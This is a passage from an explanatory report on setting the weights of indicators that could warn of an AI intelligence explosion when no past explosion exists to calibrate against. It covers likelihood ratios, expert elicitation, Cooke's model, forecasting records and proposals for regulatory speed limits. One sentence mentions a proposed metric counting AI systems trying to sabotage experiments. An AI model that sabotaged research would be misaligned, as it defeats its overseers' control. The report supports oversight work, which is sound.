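# Setting the weights of AI self-acceleration indicators without any past intelligence explosion

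## What fitting the weights requires, and what is missing

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress keeps getting faster, largely without more human researchers or chips. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. If models become good enough to do all of this work, they create a feedback loop in which each generation helps build a better successor, which then does the same work faster.

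*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the case where the stock of computer hardware stays fixed and every gain comes from software, such as better training methods or better data. Better AI researchers speed up the next improvement, but the easy improvements are made first, so each further one takes more effort. Forethought estimated that software efficiency had recently been doubling roughly every six months, compared this with the growth in the number of human researchers behind it, and concluded that the speed-up from better AI researchers probably outweighs the diminishing returns. A fixed supply of computing power also limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new model can take months. Forethought expects both constraints to slow progress, though not necessarily enough to prevent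 an explosion. Sceptics give the hardware limits more weight.

Speed is the main reason for wanting a warning. In Forethought's scenario, the first systems able to do all AI research and development (R&D) could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, and safeguards that suited the earlier systems could become inadequate. Most proposals for regulating AI also work through hardware, such as by requiring safety tests above a certain amount of training computation. A software-driven explosion might not trigger such rules, because the computation need not grow. Forethought therefore recommends watching for early signs.

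No single measurement reliably shows that AI is accelerating its own development, so a warning has to combine several measurements and weight each one. Economists can fit the weights of a financial-crisis warning to past crises, and epidemiologists can fit theirs to past outbreaks. Nobody can fit the weights of an AI self-acceleration warning this way, because there is no past intelligence explosion to fit them to.

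### Who would use the weights

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, a leading AI company, called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he asked for legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the common name for the feedback loop. Such limits require a way to measure the speed of AI progress and a rule for interpreting the measurements when indicators disagree.

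Anthropic's scaling policy already contains a trigger, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much. Applying such a threshold takes judgement even with inside access. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that much of the confidential evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

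Governments may soon face the same problem. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that were before the US Congress in early December 2026, none of them yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Only the draft SAFE AI Act deals directly with the pace of progress, by allowing a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues see delay as the draft's biggest weakness, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost at once. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes this power as a targeted authority for serious and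 immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An official with that authority would need some way of judging whether a burst of progress is the start of an intelligence explosion, possibly well before the rest of the law takes effect.

The bills do not include a method of measurement. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made the same complaint about another proposed federal framework. It pointed out that recursive self-improvement has no agreed evaluation method, and that the framework left the federal centre to develop one later with the companies whose models would be measured.

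### The candidate indicators

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed fourteen metrics in March 2026. Some come from experiments on AI systems and some from staff surveys, while others come from operational records or company accounts. Several concern human oversight rather than speed, for example the number of incidents in which an AI system tries to sabotage an experiment. For a warning of an explosion the main candidates, most of them from this set, are these:

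- A capability index condenses a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of the research group Epoch AI does, and the signal is a rise in its growth rate.
- The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, as measured by METR.
- Compute efficiency is the yearly fall in the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.
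- Researcher productivity is output per person, such as the code that each researcher contributes or the number of experiments a team completes.
- Staff surveys ask researchers how much faster AI tools make them, or whether a model could replace a newly hired junior colleague.
- The share of research done by AI is the fraction of a company's R&D work in which a model, rather than a person, does most of the task.
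- The capital share of R&D spending is the cost of computation divided by total R&D expenditure, including wages, and it should rise as machines take over work from people.

All of these indicators can move for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion. A company's capital share rises when it pays for a larger training run or when chips become more expensive. Compute efficiency can improve when a company scales up its training, because some techniques work better at larger scale. Staff may overrate a tool when it is new and underrate it once they are used to it.

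An indicator can also stop moving while AI progress accelerates, as a benchmark does once models score near its maximum. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to the benchmark's ceiling fifteen months later. The same article cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. For researcher headcount, another of the fourteen metrics, it is unclear whether a rise or a fall would indicate acceleration. Chan and colleagues treat a fall as a sign of automation, but they also expect human labour to become more valuable until no human tasks remain, in which case headcount could hold steady or rise before an intelligence explosion.

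They warn that many of the metrics lag, recording automation that has already taken place. They also warn that the pace of progress may be far from proportional to the amount of automation. AI could do nearly every research task while one remaining human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limits the pace. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically yet barely change the metrics.

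Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together, so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another, but they offer no numerical rule for doing so. The companies have not provided one either. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, reviewed what Anthropic and OpenAI publish about their own automation. Both report productivity figures and how often people have to step in when AI agents work. Anthropic also reported that as of August 2026 Claude led 26% of its R&D work, meaning that the model completed most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues found that neither company had proposed levels at which these metrics would trigger limits. Anthropic does have a threshold for the overall pace of progress, but it is separate from these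 metrics.

Because of this difficulty, Bodkin and colleagues look for a different trigger. They would have independent auditors question researchers about AI-assisted work, and stop development of any contribution that nobody responsible for it can explain. They also cite a survey of 25 AI researchers in which one respondent doubted that anyone could define a useful limit: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion it is supposed to guard against. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND. They want concrete triggers for revising plans, such as the point at which AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. That threshold is clear, but deciding how much weight to put on crossing it would require knowing how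 often a company would cross it with no explosion under way, and how often an explosion would begin with the share still at 30 or 40%.

### Fitting weights to past episodes

For a hazard with a long record, both frequencies come from counting. The analyst first fixes a trigger, say growth in some indicator above a set rate, and then goes through the past quarter by quarter, noting whether the trigger would have fired and whether the event was under way. Each quarter falls into one of four cells. Here is an invented record of 200 quarters, 20 of them during an event:

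| | Event under way | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 18 (hits) | 18 (false alarms) |
| Trigger silent | 2 (misses) | 162 (correct silence) |
| Total | 20 | 180 |

The left column gives the sensitivity, the probability that the trigger fires when the event is under way, which is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The right column gives the false alarm rate, the probability that the trigger fires in a given quarter when there is no event, which is 18 out of 180, or 10%. Dividing the sensitivity by the false alarm rate gives a likelihood ratio of 9, meaning the trigger is nine times as likely to fire during an event as outside one. The indicator's weight is the natural logarithm of this ratio, ln 9, or about 2.2.

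The logarithm is there so that weights can be added. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, takes its simplest form in odds. An event with a 10% probability has odds of 1 to 9. When the trigger fires, the analyst multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which gives 9 to 9, or 50%. A second indicator multiplies them again by its own ratio. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so for several indicators

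log odds after the signals = log odds before + weight 1 + weight 2 + …

A quarter without a signal also has a weight. With the figures in the table, such a quarter has a probability of 10% during an event and 90% otherwise, so its weight is ln(0.10/0.90), or about −2.2. For this indicator, the absence of a signal is as strong evidence against an event as a signal is for one.

Adding the weights assumes that the indicators are independent of one another within each column, which is often false. If a company gives all its staff a better coding agent, the survey results and the share of work done by AI will probably rise together, and adding both weights counts the same evidence twice. To correct for this, the analyst counts how often both indicators trigger in the same quarter, separately for periods during and outside events. Estimating the overlap therefore requires a record of past events,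 just as estimating the individual weights does.

### The empty column

Now take an AI indicator and the 30 quarters from the start of 2019 to the middle of 2026. Suppose that its trigger would have fired in three of them:

| | Explosion under way | No explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | no cases | 3 |
| Trigger silent | no cases | 27 |
| Total | 0 | 30 |

The right column still gives a false alarm rate of 3 out of 30, or 10%. The sensitivity from the left column is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so an analyst who wants a weight has to get the sensitivity from somewhere else. The weight depends heavily on the value chosen. The table below shows the results for two choices, starting from a 10% probability that an explosion is under way.

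| Assumed sensitivity | Likelihood ratio | Weight if it fires | Weight if silent | Probability after firing | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | ln 9 = 2.2 | −2.2 | 50% | 1% |
| 20% | 2 | ln 2 = 0.7 | −0.1 | 18% | 9% |

At the higher sensitivity, a signal raises the probability of an explosion to one half, which would probably be enough for a regulator to act, and a quiet quarter nearly rules an explosion out. At the lower sensitivity, a signal is only weak evidence of an explosion, and a quiet quarter is almost no evidence against one. Both rows are consistent with everything that happened between 2019 and 2026, so nobody can tell from past data which is right.

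Both figures are plausible. A capability index might well have a sensitivity near 90% if an explosion showed up promptly in the scores of released models. Its sensitivity might be nearer 20% if models had already reached the maximum benchmark scores, or if the acceleration began inside a company. Bodkin and colleagues note that AI companies use frontier models internally before releasing them. An index of public models would therefore register an internal acceleration late. The single remaining human task that Chan and colleagues describe would have a similar effect on measures of automation.

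Past data set an upper limit on an indicator's weight, but no lower limit. Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so an indicator that fires in 10% of ordinary quarters can have a weight of at most ln 10, about 2.3. If an indicator fires in half of all ordinary quarters, its weight can be at most ln 2, and one can discard it or tighten its trigger without knowing anything about explosions. If the first indicator's true sensitivity were 5%, its weight would be ln 0.5, about −0.7, and a signal would be slight evidence against an explosion. That seems unlikely for most of the indicators, but it is a real possibility for headcount, where the expected direction is in doubt.

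The right column is also uncertain, but only for the ordinary reason that the sample is small. Three firings in 30 quarters give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 27% for the false alarm rate, and the real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring quarters resemble each other. More quarters without an explosion will narrow that range but add no data to the left column.

It is too early to label the current period an intelligence explosion, even if progress has sped up. Amodei wrote in autumn 2026, in a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was driving much faster progress, and that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Cotra, from her reading of METR's assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already passed its threshold of doubled progress. They may be right, but faster progress over a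 few months could be the start of an explosion or a step up to a new steady pace, and only later progress will show which. Labelling the period now would also mean relying on the indicators themselves, so any indicator that helped to decide that an explosion was under way would automatically count as correct.

Even a complete and undisputed record of one intelligence explosion would provide little evidence for setting the weights. If a trigger fired in the only explosion on record, its observed sensitivity would be one out of one, but the 95% confidence interval for its true sensitivity would extend down to 2.5%. The data would also arrive too late to help the people who wanted a warning of that explosion.

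Sarma and colleagues describe a related gap in forecasting advanced AI, where the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods against. Forecasters can at least work on nearer questions that resolve in a year or two, but anyone setting the weight of an acceleration indicator today has to take its sensitivity from outside the historical record. The most direct way is to ask specialists for an estimate.

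## Asking experts for the weights

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or weights from specialists. Risk analysts rely on it when they have little historical data, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes its protocols as standard in high-stakes domains. In the Delphi method, the best-known protocol, experts answer questions alone, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again.

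*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts the method to AI with a protocol called IDEA, for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each expert studies the risk model and makes a first estimate of every quantity, with written reasons. The group then discusses the estimates that diverge. Afterwards, the experts revise their numbers individually, without having to agree, and the organisers combine them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which used the same protocol, experts gave four numbers for each quantity: the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two bounds. The extra numbers are meant to reduce overconfidence.

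Such a protocol can improve the answers, but the analyst still has to decide what to ask. Only one of the four common ways to ask for weights produces the logarithm of a likelihood ratio.

### Points, ranks, swings and probabilities

Suppose an analyst wants one expert's weights for three indicators: the growth of a capability index, a staff survey about how much AI speeds up their work, and the capital share of R&D spending. Each indicator has a trigger fixed in advance.

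The quickest way to get weights from an expert is to ask them to divide 100 points among the indicators. The expert might give the index 50, the survey 30 and the capital share 20. But it is hard to tell what the points measure, because the expert may be judging how well each indicator detects an explosion, how reliable its data are, or simply how important its subject seems.

Some experts can put the indicators in order but are reluctant to attach numbers. The rank-order centroid converts the order into weights by averaging all the sets of weights that add up to one and respect the order. With n indicators, the one in position k receives

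weight = (1/n) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n)

With three indicators, the top-ranked one gets a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.61, and the second and third get 0.28 and 0.11. The weights are the same whether the expert thinks the index is slightly better than the survey or far better.

In swing weighting, the expert scores each indicator's move across a stated range. The expert imagines every indicator at the bottom of its range and picks the one whose move to the top would be most alarming. Suppose this is the index, and its move from its usual growth rate to three times that rate scores 100. The expert then rates the other moves against it, giving 40 to a rise in the survey's reported speed-up from 2 to 5 times, and 20 to a rise in the capital share from 60% to 90%. Dividing each score by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. If the analyst narrowed the survey's range to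 2 to 3 times, its score should fall. Experts who divide points among the indicators see no ranges, so they have no reason to make that correction.

The remaining method is to ask experts how likely each indicator's trigger is to fire this quarter if an intelligence explosion is under way, and how likely it is to fire if there is no explosion. The first probability is the indicator's sensitivity and the second is its false alarm rate. If an expert answers 60% and 10% for the index, the likelihood ratio is 6 and the weight is ln 6, or 1.8. Answers of 80% and 40% for the survey give a ratio of 2, and answers of 45% and 30% for the capital share give 1.5.

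| Method | Capability index | Staff survey | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of points | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Swing weighting | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Logarithm of likelihood ratio | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

In this example the logarithms are in almost the same proportions as the swing weights, but weights that add up to one don't show how strong an expert thinks the evidence is. A sceptical colleague might consider all three indicators nearly worthless, with likelihood ratios of 1.20, 1.07 and 1.04. The sceptic's logarithms are about a tenth as large as the original expert's but in much the same proportions, so the two sets of weights are almost identical once each adds up to one. If all three triggers fire, starting from a 10% probability of an explosion and treating the indicators as independent, the original expert's ratios raise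 the probability to 67%, while the sceptic's raise it to 13%.

An analyst cannot tell these two people apart from weights that add up to one. The analyst could still use such weights to build a composite index, but would have to find the alarm level in some other way. Such weights also don't cover the case where the index's trigger stays silent, for which the pair of probabilities gives a weight of ln(0.40/0.90), about −0.8.

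### Why the two probabilities are hard to give

An expert asked how likely the signal is during an explosion may easily report how likely an explosion is after the signal instead. For the index in the example, these probabilities are 60% and 40%, and the gap widens as explosions become less probable. The analyst also has to specify which quarter of the explosion the question is about, because a trigger that almost never fires in the first might fire reliably by the fourth.

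The experts must also have the same event in mind. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day workshop where 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking agreed on two thresholds. A company crosses the automation threshold when giving up AI agents in its software R&D would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The rapid-improvement threshold is closer to an intelligence explosion. It requires that agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, using less than 100 times the computation that frontier developers use for training and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills.

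These definitions are specific enough to put into a question, but nobody can observe either threshold directly. To test the automation threshold, a company would have to lay off half its researchers, which no company will do. Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They suggest indicators of automation, such as how much code agents write and how helpful staff find them, but leave the weighting open. They also think the rapid-improvement threshold may never be reached, in which case its sensitivity column could never be filled in.

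Experts may also have to answer a large number of questions. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity experts estimated each risk factor at several levels of AI capability. One ransomware model, with ten factors and five levels, required 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a rationale. Seven acceleration indicators require only 14 probabilities if they are independent. If they are not, experts must consider every combination of indicators that could fire, which requires 127 probabilities for the explosion case and another 127 for the ordinary case. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend directly on which others, can reduce this number. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers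 from specialists as one of the limits of such networks.

### Weights implied by forecasts

An analyst can avoid some of these problems by asking for the expert's current probability of an explosion, and then for the probability the expert would give after seeing the signal. Converting both to odds and dividing the later odds by the earlier odds gives the likelihood ratio.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey that allows this calculation. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions. METR asked them whether there would be a threefold acceleration in effective compute, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would bring as large a relative increase as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective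 compute counts better algorithms as extra computation, so a model trained with twice the computation, using algorithms that need half as much for the same performance, represents a fourfold increase.

The AI experts gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. METR then asked for the probability assuming that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects.

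| Group | Before the result | After the result | Implied likelihood ratio | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 20% | 20.5% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 18% | 2.5 | 0.9 |

METR concluded that this observation would settle most of the disagreement between the groups, and it does bring their forecasts close together. But because the forecasts started far apart, the groups must be giving the observation very different weights. It more than doubles the odds of acceleration for the typical superforecaster, while the typical AI expert treats it as almost no evidence.

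The ratios in the table come from the medians of groups of 8 and 10 participants, so a few different answers could change them substantially. METR considers the results only suggestive. Participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude, and their written reasons indicated that some had understood the definitions differently. The survey also asked about a future acceleration, and a signal may be more or less useful for forecasting an acceleration than for detecting one already under way.

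Two other results from the pilot can be interpreted as weights. Both groups thought they would learn little if AI exceeded human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long AI research tasks, because many of them expected models to reach the benchmark's ceiling by 2027. A signal that is nearly certain whether or not the acceleration happens has a likelihood ratio near 1. By contrast, the AI experts would raise their probability of the threefold acceleration from 20% to more than 50% if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, which implies a ratio above 4. Some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

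McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, used conditional forecasts to find good indicators. They interviewed 3 superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and asked which plausible events would most change their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 forecasting questions from the answers. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the risk would change if it did or did not happen.

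The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, a measure of how much a forecaster expects an answer to change the forecast. They compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). The difference was as large for questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, but not statistically significant.

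Value of information helps in deciding which indicators to collect, but it is a poor substitute for a weight because it also depends on how often the signal occurs. Suppose there are two invented triggers, again starting from a 10% probability. The rare one fires in 2% of explosion quarters and 0.1% of ordinary ones, a likelihood ratio of 20. The common one fires in 60% and 30%, a ratio of 2. Measured simply as the average shift in the forecast, the value of the rare trigger is about 0.3 percentage points and that of the common one about 5, even though the rare trigger should count for far more when it fires.

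McCaslin and colleagues also found signs that superforecasters and experts value different evidence. The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm caused by AI, whereas the experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities and about whether developers had aligned their systems. All the experts were highly concerned about AI risk and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study cannot separate the effect of expertise from that of prior opinion.

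### Cooke's model: testing the experts

If experts disagree about a sensitivity, an analyst may want to trust some of them more than others. Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in 1991, uses a test to decide how much to trust each expert. Besides the target questions, each expert answers seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, but the expert doesn't.

For every seed the expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities p of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. After N seeds, the analyst works out the shares s of true answers that fell into each interval and measures the mismatch:

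I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly. The calibration score is then

C = 1 − χ²(2N · I(s, p))

where χ² stands for the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. C is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by bad luck, show a mismatch at least this large. With 20 seeds it behaves as follows:

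| | Below the range | Lower middle | Upper middle | Above the range | 2N · I | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 1 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 18.9 | 0.0003 |

Expert B underestimates. For seven of the twenty questions, the true answer was higher than the value B had given it a 5% chance of exceeding.

Experts could be well calibrated just by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. The score for each question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that interval i covers. The analyst then averages the scores over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives the values 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, while one who gives 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

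The pooled answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Each expert's share is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. If expert A scores about 0.63 on calibration and 0.8 on information, and expert B scores about 0.0003 and 1.2, the products are about 0.50 and 0.0004, so A's share is more than 99.9%. Calibration usually dominates in this way because it can vary by factors of thousands, while information rarely varies by more than a few times.

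For an acceleration warning, the target question could be "In what percentage of quarters during an intelligence explosion would this trigger fire?" The experts' pooled answers would give a range for the trigger's sensitivity, and so for its weight.

### What AI seed questions can test

Seed questions about AI are easy to write. An analyst could ask experts to predict the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score next quarter, or the longest time horizon that METR will have measured by the end of the year. The answers would show whether an expert can predict ordinary progress. But the target question is about what an indicator does during an intelligence explosion, and no seed question can test that because, unlike with volcanic eruptions, there are no real cases to ask about.

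Cooke's model therefore assumes that skill at predicting next quarter's benchmarks carries over. The closest available test, from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, is discouraging. The tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and specialists on nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on each long-term risk, so giving the most accurate forecasters more weight would have done little to settle the dispute over long-term risk.

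Seed scores might even favour the wrong people. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities. An expert who extrapolates trends will do well on seeds from a steady period, and Cooke's formula could give that expert nearly all the weight in the pool. But an intelligence explosion would be a departure from the trend, and those seeds don't test whether the expert knows anything about such departures.

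Forecasts can reveal a bias once their outcomes are known. On four AI questions in the tournament, progress was faster than most participants expected. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%.

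The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters, shows the same pattern more recently. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to be 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

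In a review of predictions for 2025, Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about right on RE-Bench and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Overestimates are scarce. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year.

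An expert who underestimates ordinary progress will also underestimate how often it sets off a trigger, which makes the trigger's weight too high. Suppose the expert puts the sensitivity at 60% and the false alarm rate at 5%, when the actual false alarm rate is 15%. The expert's likelihood ratio is 12 and the correct one is 4, so the weight, which is the natural log of the ratio, is 2.5 instead of 1.4. An analyst can avoid this error by taking the false alarm rate from past data and asking the experts only for the sensitivity.

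AI forecasters may eventually take over some of this work, since they could answer hundreds of conditional questions cheaply. Alexander reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier found them significantly worse on conditional ones. The specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is also testing them on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with an intelligence explosion.

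### How well people judge their own speed-up

Researchers and engineers may misjudge whether AI is speeding up their work, even if they use it every day. METR tested how well developers can judge this. From February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that the developers thought the tools were speeding them up.

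In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the original trial, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. It estimated a 4% reduction for the 47 newcomers, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took.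 METR believes that AI speeds developers up more in 2026 than it did in early 2025, but considers the new data very weak evidence of how much more.

Self-reported gains from AI have continued to rise. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought that AI had already raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 by March 2025. The trial had measured a slowdown around the same time, although the 1.3 figure refers to value, not speed. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement. METR has also criticised Anthropic's staff survey.

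The survey's exaggeration may well change over time, which would distort a trigger based on growth. A constant exaggeration would do little harm, since a survey that always reads 50% too high still shows the correct growth rate. But if hearing about one study can lower people's answers, the survey results can change while their actual speed stays the same, and we have little to check them against now that the trial method is unreliable. An expert asked for the survey's false alarm rate would have to allow for this, and may also be one of the people who misjudge their own speed.

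### Two camps and one average

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, brought AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters together to discuss the automation of AI R&D. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to very advanced systems, and the other expected slower progress and an early plateau.

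The experts had different models of how research advances. In one, AI does a growing share of the work and each improvement makes the next one faster, until productivity is hundreds of times higher. A variant begins the same way but fizzles out because the extra research yields too little improvement to keep the process going. Others reasoned from Amdahl's law, a principle of computer science that says the parts of a process that haven't been accelerated limit the speed of the whole. On this view, AI may write all the code, but people still have to come up with research programmes, so overall progress stays manageable. In an expanding-pie model, progress may be very fast but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

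Each camp can fit the same observation into its own model. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI systems that struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects a plateau sees a limit to the systems' general intelligence, while someone who expects an explosion sees poor software that developers will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, the fast camp expects those gains to speed up the automation of the rest. The slow camp replies that companies automate the easiest tasks first, so rapid gains only mean they reach the next obstacle sooner. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not be enough to get the camps to agree. Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that people with the same training, organisation and data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

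Some evidence points the other way. Before a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology had reported its results, forecasters stated how the possible outcomes would change their estimates of biological risk. After they saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates moved into a notably narrower range, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. But most acceleration indicators don't provide evidence as clear as the outcome of that controlled experiment.

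The disagreement can have a large effect on an average. Take a trigger that fires when AI does more than half of a company's research tasks, and suppose both camps think it would fire in 90% of explosion quarters. The fast camp thinks that automation on this scale would rarely occur without an explosion, and puts the false alarm rate at 10%. The slow camp expects companies to get there in any case and puts it at 80%. With a prior probability of 10%, the invented figures work out as follows:

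| Whose figures | Likelihood ratio | Weight | Probability after the trigger fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast camp | 9 | 2.2 | 50% |
| Slow camp | 1.1 | 0.1 | 11% |
| Average of the two weights | 3.2 | 1.2 | 26% |
| Average of the probabilities, then the weight | 2 | 0.7 | 18% |

Neither average matches any expert's view, and the two differ only because they are calculated differently. The result also depends on who is on the panel. If three-quarters of the panel came from the fast camp, the average weight would rise to about 1.7 without any new evidence. When the camps favour different indicators, as the participants in the conditional-trees study did, averaging one camp's high weights with the other's low weights moves the result towards equal weights. Equal weights may be a reasonable choice, but here they would not reflect agreement among the experts.

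This is the case for reporting each camp's weights separately. A regulator would see that the probability is 50% on one set of assumptions and 11% on the other, and could prepare for both. If both sets of weights gave a high probability, the alarm would not depend on which camp was right. If only one did, the regulator could order a closer inspection or cheap precautions before considering a halt. The regulator would still have to decide how much to trust each camp, and would need some rule for that when choosing whether to act or wait. Averaging makes the same decision implicitly, because each camp counts in proportion to the number of its members who took part.

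Separate reports also make part of the dispute testable. In the example, the camps agree on the sensitivity but differ on the false alarm rate, and ordinary quarters do provide evidence about that rate. If AI came to do more than half of the research at several companies and the pace of progress stayed steady for two years, the fast camp's 10% would look much too low. Its members might answer that the explosion was merely late, but they would still have to change a number they had written down beforehand, and everyone could see the size of the change.

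## Expert-set weights in fields with few or no events

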